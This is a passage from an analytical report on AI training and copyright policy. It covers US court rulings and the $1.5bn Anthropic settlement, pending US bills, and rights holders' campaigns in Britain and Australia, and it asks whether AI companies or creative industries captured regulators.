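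The White House addressed copyright in its March 2026 legislative recommendations for a national AI policy. The administration said it believed that training on copyrighted material is lawful, but it acknowledged the opposing arguments and advised Congress to leave the question to the courts. It suggested that Congress consider letting rights holders negotiate payment collectively without breaking antitrust law, as long as the legislation did not say when a developer needs a licence. It also backed a federal framework against unauthorised digital replicas.

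This is surprisingly close to what Perlmutter's office had recommended. The two disagree about how much training is fair use, but both would leave that question to judges, clarify antitrust rules for collective licensing, and protect people against digital replicas. Developers still had to win in court, even though the President agreed with them.

### What the judges have decided

By May 2025 there were dozens of AI copyright lawsuits in the US. Four rulings have shaped the argument about fair use most.

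| Ruling | What the developer copied | Was it fair use? |
|---|---|---|
| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, trial court, February 2025 | Summaries of points of law | No |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic*, trial court, June 2025 | Books, some bought and millions pirated | Yes for training; no for keeping a pirated library |
| *Kadrey v. Meta*, trial court, June 2025 | Books from pirate libraries | Yes, on the evidence these authors had offered |
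| *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, appeals court, September 2026 | As in the trial court | No |

The *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings came two days apart from the same federal court in San Francisco, and the judges disagreed about market dilution. In *Bartz*, William Alsup rejected the argument, reasoning that authors could no more complain about competition from a model than about schools that teach children to write well. In *Kadrey*, Vince Chhabria rejected that comparison because a model can produce far more competing books than schoolchildren could. He expected dilution to defeat fair use in many cases. But the thirteen authors suing Meta had hardly any evidence of it, so Meta won, and Chhabria said his ruling did not mean that Meta's conduct was lawful.

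Technology companies could count both rulings as victories, but *Kadrey* also showed authors' lawyers fairly clearly how to win the next case.

The *Ross* case is older and more unusual. Ross Intelligence was a start-up that let lawyers type in a legal question and get back relevant passages from court opinions, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) explains. It trained its tool on material derived from headnotes, the short case summaries that editors write for Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Ross did not generate its own text, and it competed directly with Westlaw.

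On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Thomson Reuters' win (Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*). The judges played down the importance of this first appellate ruling and called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

Others have read more into *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. Madigan (2026) gives the Copyright Alliance's view in the title, *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from the Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to knowledge, argues that the court should not have treated the headnotes as protected. Copyright does not cover ideas, and a summary of a legal point can be so close to the point itself that there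 is hardly any other way to put it.

Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, gave the broadest reading of the ruling, that it defeats fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. If that were the rule, publishers could nearly guarantee a win by selling a few training licences. That reading is hard to reconcile with the judges' insistence that they were deciding an ordinary dispute between competitors. The ruling binds only federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Most of the large generative AI cases are in California and New York, where judges can choose whether to follow it. Still, many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, so rights holders may try to sue there.

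### How a lawsuit became $1.5 billion

*Bartz* shows how rights holders can lose on training and still get paid. Anthropic had built a permanent digital library partly by buying print books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages, and Alsup had no objection to that. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries. Alsup held that later training on some of them was fair use but did not excuse the downloading, so the authors could take the piracy claim to trial.

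US law made that claim very dangerous for Anthropic. An owner who registered a work in time can claim a sum set by the court without proving any loss, normally at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. The final list contained 482,460 works, so the possible awards ran from about $362m to $72bn. In a made-up example, a company that saw a 15% chance of a $10bn judgment and an 85% chance of paying nothing would break even by settling for $1.5bn, and it might pay more to avoid the risk of ruin.

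In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5bn settlement, or about $3,000 per work before lawyers' fees and any split between author and publisher. It also promised to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw its models. The settlement was approved in July 2026, according to Mills.

The way the authors sued mattered as much as the law. Recovering $3,000 would not be worth years of legal fees for an author suing alone. But three authors could sue on behalf of a class that included everyone in the same position unless they opted out, and the lawyers worked for a share of the proceeds. This dealt with Olson's collective action problem by making authors who had never joined an organisation or signed a letter part of a claim large enough to frighten one of the biggest AI companies.

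The class left many people out, though, because it covered only books registered with the Copyright Office in time. That is one reason seven million files came down to fewer than half a million works. Many foreign authors never register in the US because they don't need to at home.

Anthropic paid the settlement for piracy, so Mills's description of the sum as a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material is misleading. On Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could have bought a copy of each book and trained on it lawfully. At an illustrative price of $15 a copy, the 482,460 books would have cost about $7m, roughly a two-hundredth of the settlement, and authors would have earned a royalty on at most one sale per book. The settlement gives developers a strong reason to stop using pirate libraries but a much weaker one to buy training licences. It also covered only past conduct and gave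 Anthropic no permission for the future.

Rights holders seem to have noticed that developers are legally vulnerable over how they obtained their copies. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, claiming among other things that the company had bypassed technological protections. Such a claim might succeed even if training is fair use.

Lawsuits give rights holders bargaining power only while the result is uncertain. A developer has no reason to settle or buy a license if it is sure it will win, and rights holders who expect certain victory will hold out for more. Small developers feel the most pressure to settle. Ross, for example, shut down in 2021, more than five years before the appeal ended, and blamed the cost of the litigation.

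### Bills waiting in Congress

Rights holders have supported several bills, and two of them show what they want from Congress.

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. People could sue those who make or distribute unauthorised replicas, and online platforms would have to take replicas down after a complaint. Record labels, studios and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA support the bill, and so do OpenAI and Google's YouTube. Developers can easily support it because it regulates what a model produces and doesn't restrict training. Civil liberties groups have objected that platforms would remove lawful parody and criticism as a precaution.

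The TRAIN Act would let owners who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on their work get a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, without first starting a full lawsuit. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court could presume that the developer had copied the work. The European Parliament later proposed a similar presumption. The TRAIN Act would not make developers publish a list of what they trained on, so it avoids some of the objections about trade secrets, but each owner would have to ask each developer separately.

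Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. In an interview with the Chamber of Commerce, published in *Shira Perlmutter Honored for Years of Service to IP Community* (Watts, 2026), Perlmutter put a federal digital replica right first among five subjects ripe for legislation. None of the other four was about AI training, and she said the 1976 Act could handle most of the challenges AI poses. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which covers intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, but not the cloning of a singer's voice to sell records.

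Both bills have sponsors from both parties, which is unusual enough to be encouraging. But they will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Whether "stalled" is the right word

Developers mostly didn't ask Congress for a training exception, so American rights holders cannot claim to have blocked one in the way that British campaigners blocked the opt-out. They prevented, or at least did not face, a formal government intervention on the developers' side. The White House's own recommendations left the question to judges. People often describe the American dispute as stalled, which fits the rights holders' bills better than the training exception, since the bills have supporters but have not moved.

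Since the start of 2025, US trial courts have issued conflicting rulings, an appeals court has ruled for a rights holder, and litigation has led to a payment larger than any that creators have obtained from AI companies by lobbying in Britain or the EU.

It is also hard to say which side gains from waiting. Developers keep training models in the meantime, and their products become harder to give up. But every new model trained on unlicensed works could add to the damages developers owe if they lose. The prediction that defenders of existing law usually win doesn't help much here, because both sides say they are defending existing law.

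A ruling on a chatbot from an appeals court in California or New York could change who wants legislation. If developers lost, they would probably ask Congress for the exception they have so far avoided requesting, and rights holders would have a bill to oppose. Rights holders would be the ones needing a new law if developers won.

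## Was it the lobbying that stopped the exceptions?

British ministers have twice dropped a broad copyright exception after rights holders campaigned against it, and Australian ministers ruled one out in October 2025. How much credit the campaigns deserve depends on what would have happened without them, since governments also abandon many plans that hardly anyone has fought.

How often a campaign makes the difference depends on how likely plans are to fail without one. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has a 90% chance of failing if rights holders campaign against it and a 50% chance if they don't. Of 100 plans that face a campaign, 90 would fail, but 50 of those would have failed anyway. The campaign would therefore have made the difference in 40 of the 90 failures, or 44%. If the chance of failing without a campaign were only 20%, that share would rise to 78%. Each rival explanation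 below is a reason to think that the exceptions were likely to fail anyway.

### Other reasons to retreat

Changing the law is harder than keeping it. Baumgartner's study of Washington lobbying found that most proposals get nowhere, whoever opposes them, and the same inertia has protected the EU's exception from its critics. Inertia explains less in Britain, where the government used its large Commons majority to reject every transparency amendment the Lords sent back. Ministers could probably have passed an exception had they been willing to take the criticism. Inertia and lobbying also overlap, since a veto point stops a plan only if somebody uses it.

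The 2022 plan was easier to drop because Britain changed prime minister twice between its announcement in June and its withdrawal the following February. A new government can abandon an inherited plan without much embarrassment.

Developers' lack of enthusiasm for the UK's opt-out is a good explanation of the government's retreat in March 2026, but not of the other cases. The UK's 2022 plan had no opt-out, as several developers wanted, but ministers still dropped the plan within eight months. In Australia, the government ruled out an exception even though Scott Farquhar, the chair of the Tech Council, had argued on national television that copyright was holding back AI.

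Governments may also have been waiting for the American courts, though the timing doesn't fit this explanation very well. The UK government said it would watch foreign lawsuits, and Australian Treasury officials made a similar point in a briefing note for their minister. They counted about 81 AI copyright cases before US courts in February 2026 and warned that Anthropic's reliance on fair use was legally unsettled, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). But by the autumn of 2025, the two best-known American rulings on generative AI had both favoured the developers on training. A government following US judges should have become more open to an exception, but Australia ruled one out that autumn.

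The remaining explanation is the weak economic evidence. British officials could not put a value on any of their four options, which must have made the exception harder to defend. But the evidence was no better in June 2022, when the government chose the most permissive option. Ministers often act on weak evidence if nobody makes them produce it. The Lords did make them produce it in 2025, since the government conceded the impact assessment while it was trying to get the data bill through.

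The order of events was different again in Australia. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, suggested an exception in August 2025. Ministers rejected it in October, before the Commission had finished its inquiry. The Commission later recommended waiting three years before creating any AI exception, as the Digital Creators Coalition (2026), an international alliance of rights holders' groups, reminded the prime minister. Ministers had already announced their decision by then, so the Commission's change of mind cannot have caused it.

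### Two countries that acted before the campaigns

Japan and Singapore adopted broad exceptions when hardly anyone was campaigning about AI.

Japan had allowed computer analysis of copyright works since 2010. For the wider reform of 2018, the Agency for Cultural Affairs asked businesses which new uses the law was obstructing, and took the answers to an advisory council of scholars, lawyers and industry representatives, including rights holders. It also invited public comments. Rights holders worried less about computer analysis than about an open-ended fair use clause on the American model, which they had resisted for years. The new law avoided such a clause and instead listed several kinds of permitted use, including those where nobody is meant to enjoy the work as a reader or listener would. Officials reasoned that analysing a novel by computer would not normally reduce its sales, an assumption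 that was more plausible before computers could write novels.

Singapore's Ministry of Law and its intellectual property office began consulting in 2016, held public meetings, published their conclusions in 2019 and consulted again on a draft bill in early 2021. Some publishers objected that they already sold licences for data mining. The government went ahead with an exception that covers commercial use and overrides contracts that forbid mining. The dispute stayed among specialists, with no public campaign like Britain's newspaper covers and silent album.

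Two governments legislated when opposition was mild, and two others retreated when it was strong. The EU's 2019 exception fits the same pattern, since it also passed with little public attention. This is decent evidence that mobilisation matters, but the countries differ in other ways too. Singapore's governing party has a dominant majority and faces few veto points. Japan was widening a rule it already had. Creators also had much less to lose before generative AI, which may be why rights holders were quiet.

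Later events in Japan are more informative. In 2023 associations of newspaper, magazine and book publishers did mobilise, and called for changes to the exception. The Agency for Cultural Affairs received about 25,000 comments on draft guidance and in March 2024 published a final version explaining when the exception does not apply, but the statute stayed the same. Singapore has also been slow to change its exception. When the Singapore Academy of Law (2026) reviewed it in January, it talked to newspaper and broadcasting companies and the book publishers' association, as well as Microsoft and a software trade body. Rights holders are now consulted, but on the terms of an exception that has been law since 2021.

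Rights holders' organisations list more successes. The Digital Creators Coalition told the Australian prime minister that Chile, Colombia, Hong Kong and the UK had all considered weakening copyright for AI training and then decided against it. The coalition is a campaign group that chose its own examples, and it did not explain why each government changed its mind. It also cited India, but that case is weak evidence of creators' power because the proposal there was for compulsory licensing, which the technology industry and the US government also opposed.

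### How Australian creators won in October 2025

Australia is the best test of the campaign's effect, because the developers wanted the exception and kept asking for it after they lost.

Much of what is known about the first round comes from a participant, Pickard, who runs public affairs at APRA AMCOS. His *Anatomy of a campaign* describes how creative organisations prepared. In mid-2023 APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for more than 128,000 songwriters, composers and music publishers, helped convene a roundtable of creative industries whose participants signed a joint statement. By the end of that year the Attorney-General had set up a reference group on copyright and AI that included them. In 2024 APRA AMCOS published a survey of more than 4,000 music creators, which other organisations could also use. That November a Senate committee recommended that developers disclose the copyrighted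 works in their training data, and license and pay for them, as IF Magazine reported.

These groups were therefore organised well before the Productivity Commission floated the exception. Pickard remembers hearing caller after caller on Melbourne talkback radio defend copyright law, a subject he admits most Australians find "brain numbingly boring". On 26 October 2025 the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, ruled out the exception. Her department said the exception would have let developers use Australian works "for free and without permission".

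Less than three months passed between the backlash and the decision, and none of the rival explanations accounts for that speed. Still, ruling out the exception was easy, because the government had never proposed it and Australian governments often ignore the Productivity Commission. The Commission's 2016 recommendation of fair use also failed. Pickard credits a broad coalition with that defeat too, but two rejected recommendations could equally mean that Australian politicians don't much like changing copyright.

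He also writes that Britain's withdrawal of its first exception in 2023 strengthened the Australians' arguments. Britain's retreat, whatever caused it, made Australia's easier, so the two results are not independent tests of lobbying.

### Data centres for copyright

The October 2025 decision held for about eight months. In May 2026, eighteen media and creative organisations warned the government not to reopen the subject, and in late June the press reported that parts of the government were considering a change. Publishers and other creative bodies went to Canberra the following week, according to the International Publishers Association's *Australian creative industries push back against proposed changes to copyright law*. They brought an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures (AdNews, *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech’s copyright violations*, 2026).

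The developers had made a better offer. According to the Treasury briefing note, released under freedom of information law, Anthropic's proposed investment of US$15bn in Australian AI infrastructure was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". Anthropic wanted to know what it would owe, particularly to the many small rights holders who are hard to identify and license one by one, and did not ask for a complete exemption.

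David Pocock, an independent senator, alleged that the cabinet was considering a much larger bargain, a copyright carve-out in return for at least A$50bn of data centres and about A$350m a year for a creative fund. Ministers called his description inaccurate. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the prospect of investment had nonetheless divided the governing Labor party. The AI companies' idea of a fund for creators also met resistance, according to *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026).

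On 15 July the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, seemed to side with the creators. He said that not everything made in the country was "up for grabs" (Manfredi's *Australia vs. AI* (2026)). He promised that no company would train AI on Australian work unless the artist had control of it, including its price, and added that "anything less, is theft" (AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026)). Record labels, authors and News Corp welcomed the speech.

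Two months later Pocock tabled screenshots of a confidential consultation document called "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes the two options in it:

- A developer that had signed financial deals with enough rights companies could then train on any Australian material that its owner had not protected.
- A developer would sign deals with rights holders' organisations and collecting societies, which could also license works by people in the same industry who had never joined.

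Under either option, creators who objected would have to "digitally protect" their work. A developer might satisfy the first option by signing with three record labels and two publishers. It could then train on demos from a songwriter's own website unless she had blocked it, even though she had no part in those deals. Under the second option, a collecting society would at least have negotiated a payment that might reach her.

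The shadow attorney-general, Michaelia Cash, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". She was nearly right about the opt-out, but the plan required payment, unlike the exception ministers had rejected. The plan is harder to reconcile with the July promise, because a songwriter who has to accept whatever the deal or the society provides does not control the price of her work. The government replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have both control and compensation.

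OpenAI's policy chief, Ann O'Leary, met officials that week and reportedly said the company wasn't ready to discuss training in Australia until the copyright barriers were removed. Yet Information Age also reported that Anthropic was taking space in a proposed A$32bn data centre hub in Queensland, even though the law hadn't changed. Anthropic was expected to run Claude models there but not train them. Some of the investment evidently did not depend on copyright, and ministers could have used that to bargain harder.

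### Where Australia stood in December 2026

The campaign grew after the leak. More than 60 organisations, many of them American or European, signed a letter that the News/Media Alliance (2026) published on 19 October. They called the proposals an exception "in all but name" and argued that Australia could become a place to launder infringement.

In November the record labels' association released a poll of 1,524 adults. Laguilles (2026), in *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training*, reports that 78% wanted to keep the rule that developers need permission and 9% wanted to change it. The sampling error is only about 2.5 percentage points. The bigger problems are that an interested party paid for the poll and that respondents could support artists' rights without giving anything up. A minister can't tell from the poll how many people would vote differently because of copyright,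 or how many would still want to keep the rule if they thought jobs in a new data centre depended on changing it.

By mid-November there were still two options, but press accounts of them had changed. Developers would either pay into a central fund for creators or sign a minimum number of agreements before using unprotected online material, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Former ACCC chair urges government to rethink proposed AI copyright reforms* (2026). Rod Sims, the former competition regulator behind the code that made Google and Meta pay Australian publishers, opposed both. He thought foreign rights holders might challenge them under the constitution, which requires "just terms" when the government acquires property. The same article put expected data centre investment at A$150bn over ten years.

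On 24 November a joint select committee of Parliament recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to collect payment from companies that train language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that don't comply. It also wanted transparency about training data. Bansal's *AI is learning from creators’ work* (2026) points out that the committee did not explain how payment would work. Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that the opposition parties (the Coalition) also backed a change, while the music industry still opposed any. APRA AMCOS's *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026) welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

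The committee's recommendations are not law. The government expects to publish draft legislation in early 2027. Meanwhile, the law firm Shine Lawyers is investigating a class action against five large developers.

By the autumn of 2026, Australian rights holders had more signatures, more foreign allies and a prime minister's promise, but they were in a worse position than a year before. The biggest change was in the value of the developers' offer. This roughly fits Peltzman's model, in which a politician adjusts policy as each side's support becomes worth more or less. The campaign may still have changed the range of options. The proposal in August 2025 was for free use, while every option ministers were considering in late 2026 involved some payment.

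### What officials respond to

Research on public comments suggests that the campaigns' template letters did little by themselves. Political scientists have studied this most closely in the United States, where federal agencies must consider public comments before they make a rule. Steven Balla and colleagues looked at more than a thousand mass campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency and found little sign that they changed its rules. Tran and colleagues describe a survey of 115 former regulators from the same agency, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

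Even a detailed comment may not change a rule. Tran and colleagues also describe Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that agencies made no change to the binding text in about two thirds of the cases where they cited a comment. Love argues that agencies cite comments partly to protect themselves in court. Other studies have found that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do.

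Tran and colleagues collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They discarded 10,452 comments that were under two pages, about 80% of them from individuals, and removed duplicates from mass campaigns. Among the remaining comments, those from businesses cited less evidence than others of the same length, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study cannot show whether template letters on AI work, because it left them out.

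All of this concerns officials who write technical rules, but elected ministers made the British and Australian decisions, and they care more about how many people a campaign can mobilise. The UK Government listed strength of feeling among its reasons for retreating. That is some evidence that the lobbying had an effect, though it is also a more flattering reason to give than that developers didn't want the exception either.

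Lobbying spending explains the pattern poorly. In the EU, 733 technology companies and associations declared a total of €151m a year in the public lobbying register in 2025, up from €113m two years earlier, according to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. In the US, Meta reported about $24m of federal lobbying in 2024, OpenAI about $1.8m and Anthropic about $0.7m. The trade bodies for record labels and film studios each usually report less than $10m a year.

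These totals cover every subject an organisation lobbies on, and American filings don't break them down by issue, so nobody can say how much was spent on copyright. Britain and Australia, where rights holders did best, don't require companies to publish their lobbying budgets. Even if Australia did, the figures would not include the data centres that developers promised, which were their most effective argument there but don't count as lobbying expenditure.

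### How much credit the campaigns deserve

| Decision | Rights holders' opposition | Did developers want it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2018 | Mild | Yes | Adopted |
| Singapore, 2021 | Mild | Yes | Adopted |
| UK, 2022–23 | Strong, mostly out of public view | Yes | Dropped |
| UK, 2024–26 | Strong and public | Many were lukewarm | Dropped |
| Australia, 2025 | Strong and public | Yes | Ruled out |
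| Australia, 2026 | Strong and public | Yes, and they linked investment to it | Undecided |

Confidence is high that the campaign caused the concessions the Lords won from British ministers in 2025, namely the economic assessment, the report on copyright and a deadline for both. The government resisted, lost votes and then conceded, and none of the rival explanations accounts for that sequence. Confidence is also high that campaigning is why the Australian government rejected the exception so quickly and publicly in October 2025. Confidence is only medium that an exception would otherwise have become law there, since the government had not adopted the idea.

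Both British retreats belong in the medium category. In 2023 the developers wanted the exception and ministers had already announced it, which suggests the campaign caused the retreat, but the changes of prime minister made retreating easier. By 2026 the campaign was far bigger, but more of the other explanations also applied: ministers faced weak evidence, unsettled American law and developers who saw little value in the plan. They might well have let it lapse eventually, but the campaign probably made them drop it sooner and say so. Australia's shift from free use towards payment also rates medium, because the developers had their own reasons to offer a fund.

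We have low confidence that lobbying explains why the United States has no statutory exception, because developers there mostly preferred to rely on fair use. We are even less confident that any of these wins is permanent. The British government has not ruled out returning to an opt-out, and Australian ministers started consulting on one in less than a year.

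## Was either side guilty of regulatory capture?

Creators' groups accused technology companies of capturing the British government. Critics of copyright replied that record labels and publishers had been writing copyright law in their own favour for a century. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, an industry has captured policy if its own efforts moved that policy away from a stated public interest. Neither accusation meets this test on what is publicly known about the UK's exception, though some narrower charges look stronger.

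### AI companies and British ministers

The creators' main evidence of regulatory capture was the AI Opportunities Action Plan. Ministers commissioned it in July 2024 from Matt Clifford, who had co-founded Entrepreneur First, a company that invests in technology start-ups. He recommended making the UK's text and data mining rules at least as competitive as the EU's. An investor who advises the government on rules for his own industry has a conflict of interest, whatever his motives.

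But the idea of an exception predates the plan. The Intellectual Property Office had announced a broader one two years before Clifford started work, and the consultation that favoured an opt-out opened a month before the government published the plan. Ministers may well have known his views by then, so he could have strengthened their preference.

AI companies had access to the government. In February 2025, while the copyright consultation was still open, the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic about using AI in public services. OpenAI signed one that July. Neither memorandum changed copyright law, but a department seeking a company's investment has a reason not to annoy it.

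Several senior politicians also went to work for these companies. Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister, spent six years at Meta. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI, and Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. A minister who hopes for such a job might hesitate to offend a future employer. Sunak's case doesn't fit this theory well, because he was prime minister when the government dropped its first exception.

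The government also dropped the second exception, which is a bigger problem for the accusers. They have a better case on the transparency duty, which ministers resisted through five defeats in the Lords. The public interest is easier to define here, since it lies in authors being able to find out who used their work. Ministers did what most developers wanted, but nobody has shown that developers changed ministers' minds. Ministers also had their own reasons, including the cost of a regulator and the risk that foreign companies would keep products out of Britain.

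### What the research on AI companies found

The best-known study of capture in AI policy is now an old one. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024. One was with a group, so they spoke to more than 17 experts, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewers showed them a table of ways in which companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most. These came up most often:

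- agenda-setting, or steering which problems and remedies officials discuss (15 interviews);
- advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13);
- academic capture, for example through research funding (10);
- information management, which includes withholding facts that regulators need (9);
- status, where officials defer to prestigious executives and engineers (7);
- media capture (7).

Interviewees gave the secrecy around training data as an example of information management. A transparency duty would address that directly.

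Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They were more worried about weak rules, or none, than about rules that kept out competitors. They also named 14 goals for regulation, which suggests how hard it is to agree on the public interest that capture is supposed to harm.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues offer later evidence in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Ten instances, three of them in the UK, involved people moving between government and industry. In four of the ten, officials held a stake in a company while in office.

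These numbers are weak evidence of how common capture is, and the researchers do not claim to measure that. They took 25 articles from a collection they had built up while discussing capture, and 75 from Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second. The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article, and before comparing notes they had marked exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and had none in common in 35.

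The list is broad enough to cover the creative industries too. One mechanism is a media campaign against a particular decision, which fits the "Make It Fair" newspaper covers fairly well. Birhane and colleagues also count companies' contentious readings of copyright law as a mechanism of capture, although American judges have accepted some of those readings. Using one of these tactics would not by itself meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

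### Copyright as a bargain between industries

The legal scholar Jessica Litman made the classic case against rights holders in *Copyright, Compromise, and Legislative History* (1987) and *Digital Copyright* (2001). She traced how Congress, from the early 1900s, asked the affected industries to negotiate copyright laws among themselves and then enacted much of what they had agreed. The industries that negotiated got exceptions tailored to their business, while readers and industries too new to be included got little. Film-makers took no part in the talks that produced the Copyright Act of 1909, and Congress had to amend it for them three years later.

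A 1998 US law comes closer to capture than anything in the AI dispute. It added 20 years to copyrights, including those on existing works. If the purpose of copyright is to encourage new work, extending it for existing works did almost nothing for the public. For example, a longer copyright on George Gershwin's songs could not encourage him to write more, because he died in 1937. Disney and the Gershwin family's trust had lobbied for the law. Anyone alleging capture can therefore identify the public interest, how the law departed from it, and who lobbied for the change.

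The same industries now say they are defending existing law, but their earlier lobbying helped shape that law. Keeping it unchanged therefore does not necessarily benefit the public.

Communia, a European association that campaigns for the public domain, has defended the EU's copyright exception, which lets rightsholders opt out, and Creative Commons has argued that fair use probably covers most training in the United States. Both worry that requiring a licence for every use would extend copyright from a work's wording to the facts and patterns people can learn from it. That would burden researchers, archives and small non-profit projects as well as OpenAI. They also doubt that copyright is a good remedy for lost jobs, since a fully licensed model can still replace a copywriter.

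Licensing may also favour large catalogues and large developers, because each deal has a fixed cost. Suppose a developer would pay £5 per work and negotiating any licence costs £10,000. A label with a million recordings would collect £5m. A novelist with ten books would collect £50, so nobody would bother to negotiate with her. Google could afford a £200m bill for licences, but a bill that size would keep a start-up out of the market.

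Rights holders reply that free use favours large developers even more than licensing does, because they have the computing power to exploit it. They see a licence as an ordinary business cost, like electricity, and say collective licences are the way to include small owners. In Britain, the Copyright Licensing Agency announced one for AI training in 2025, working with the authors' society ALCS. A collective licence could also cost start-ups less, for instance if the fee were linked to revenue. These are good answers if such licences attract enough buyers, which depends on how courts rule on AI training.

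In *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) suggest a more speculative remedy, in which AI agents could negotiate for individual creators and so lower the fixed cost of each deal. They admit that the agents might collude or fail to coordinate, and they want institutions to supervise them.

Rights holders' intentions and actions are easy to prove because they publicised them on newspaper front pages, but it is harder to show that the public lost. The government could not determine in its own assessment which of the four options was best, so nobody can yet show that dropping the opt-out moved policy away from the public interest. The authors and artists in the campaign may also have had different interests from the companies that campaigned with them.

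### Who gets the licensing money

By April 2026 rights holders and AI companies had signed about 280 content deals, according to Jurcys and Fenwick. OpenAI's agreement with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250m. Most contracts are confidential, so no reliable figure exists for the share of the money that reaches creators.

The major record groups are the clearest case of companies fighting AI developers and then making deals with them. In June 2024 the three groups, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, two start-ups whose software generates songs. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025 and agreed to license its music for a new service. Warner made deals with both start-ups the next month, and said artists and songwriters could choose whether the services used their voices, names and compositions.

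Some artists' representatives objected to Universal's deal at once. The Music Artists Coalition, an American advocacy group, warned that artists tend to end up with "scraps" when companies talk of partnership. Five months earlier, Lord Brennan had predicted in the House of Lords that much the same would happen to songwriters.

Giving artists a choice over the use of their voices does not determine how a label shares the money from an AI deal. Suppose a label signs a deal worth £100m with an AI company. If it treats the whole sum as royalties and its artists are due 20%, they are owed £20m, though the label may keep part of that to recover advances it has already paid them. If it takes £60m of the value in shares, the artists' contracts may not entitle them to any of that £60m.

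Something similar happened when the labels sold shares in Spotify in 2018. Sony paid artists their part of the proceeds even if they still owed money on their advances. Warner put its artists' payments toward what they owed, so some received no cash.

Book deals vary just as much. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 each for a three-year AI training licence and kept the same amount. Authors could refuse, and the comedy writer Daniel Kibblesmith did publicly, calling the offer "abominable". The academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its authors' work, and many authors learned of the deal from the news.

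Creators do not all want the same deal either. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalysed a survey of 252 American artists. About 22% agreed both that AI art models threatened art workers and that the models were a positive development. The largest subgroup of that 22%, 18 people, wanted disclosure and thought artists should own the output, but would have donated their own work for training. Most respondents were visual artists and only nine were musicians, so the survey is weak evidence of how songwriters feel.

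A body that speaks for "creators" is bound to simplify their views. This is normal in politics, but it makes it harder to assume that the coalition's demands match the public interest, or even the interests of all its members.

### How a deal can end a member's campaign

A deal can also change what a member has to gain from campaigning. In the earlier made-up example, a £1m campaign was worth £2m to a label that stood to lose £20m from an exception. If the label then signs contracts that guarantee it £15m of that income whatever happens to the law, it has only £5m left at risk. The same campaign is now worth £500,000 to the label, which is less than the £1m cost, so the label stops paying for it.

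The songwriters who relied on the label's money have lost their main funder, although their own position has not improved. A developer could weaken a coalition this way by signing with its two or three richest members. It could do so without meaning to, because those members also own the catalogues it most wants.

In practice the effect seems to be weaker. Licences expire, and an exception would leave a label with little to sell at renewal. News Corp signed with OpenAI in May 2024, but its subsidiaries sued the AI search company Perplexity later that year, and it continued to oppose an exception in Australia. An AI company that has bought a licence may even want stricter enforcement so that its competitors have to pay too. Companies with deals are more likely to lose interest in matters that their contracts already cover, such as disclosure. An unsigned songwriter would need a law to get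 the right to audit training data that a label can negotiate in its own contract.

### Do safety rules serve the leading laboratories?

People who want safety-oriented regulation also face accusations that safety rules protect the largest AI companies from competition and that those companies use talk of safety to avoid binding rules. Both accusations could be true of the same company at different times.

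Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture. Dickinson cites Metcalf's reasons: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials therefore ask the leading companies what good practice is, and those companies describe their own.

Dickinson's main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer had threatened to put a strict privacy measure to a public vote. Legislators rushed through their own law with help from industry lobbyists, who softened it. Large companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones. Dickinson concedes that the law still gave people meaningful new rights. On those facts it looks like weak capture at most, and privacy campaigners would probably still prefer it to no law.

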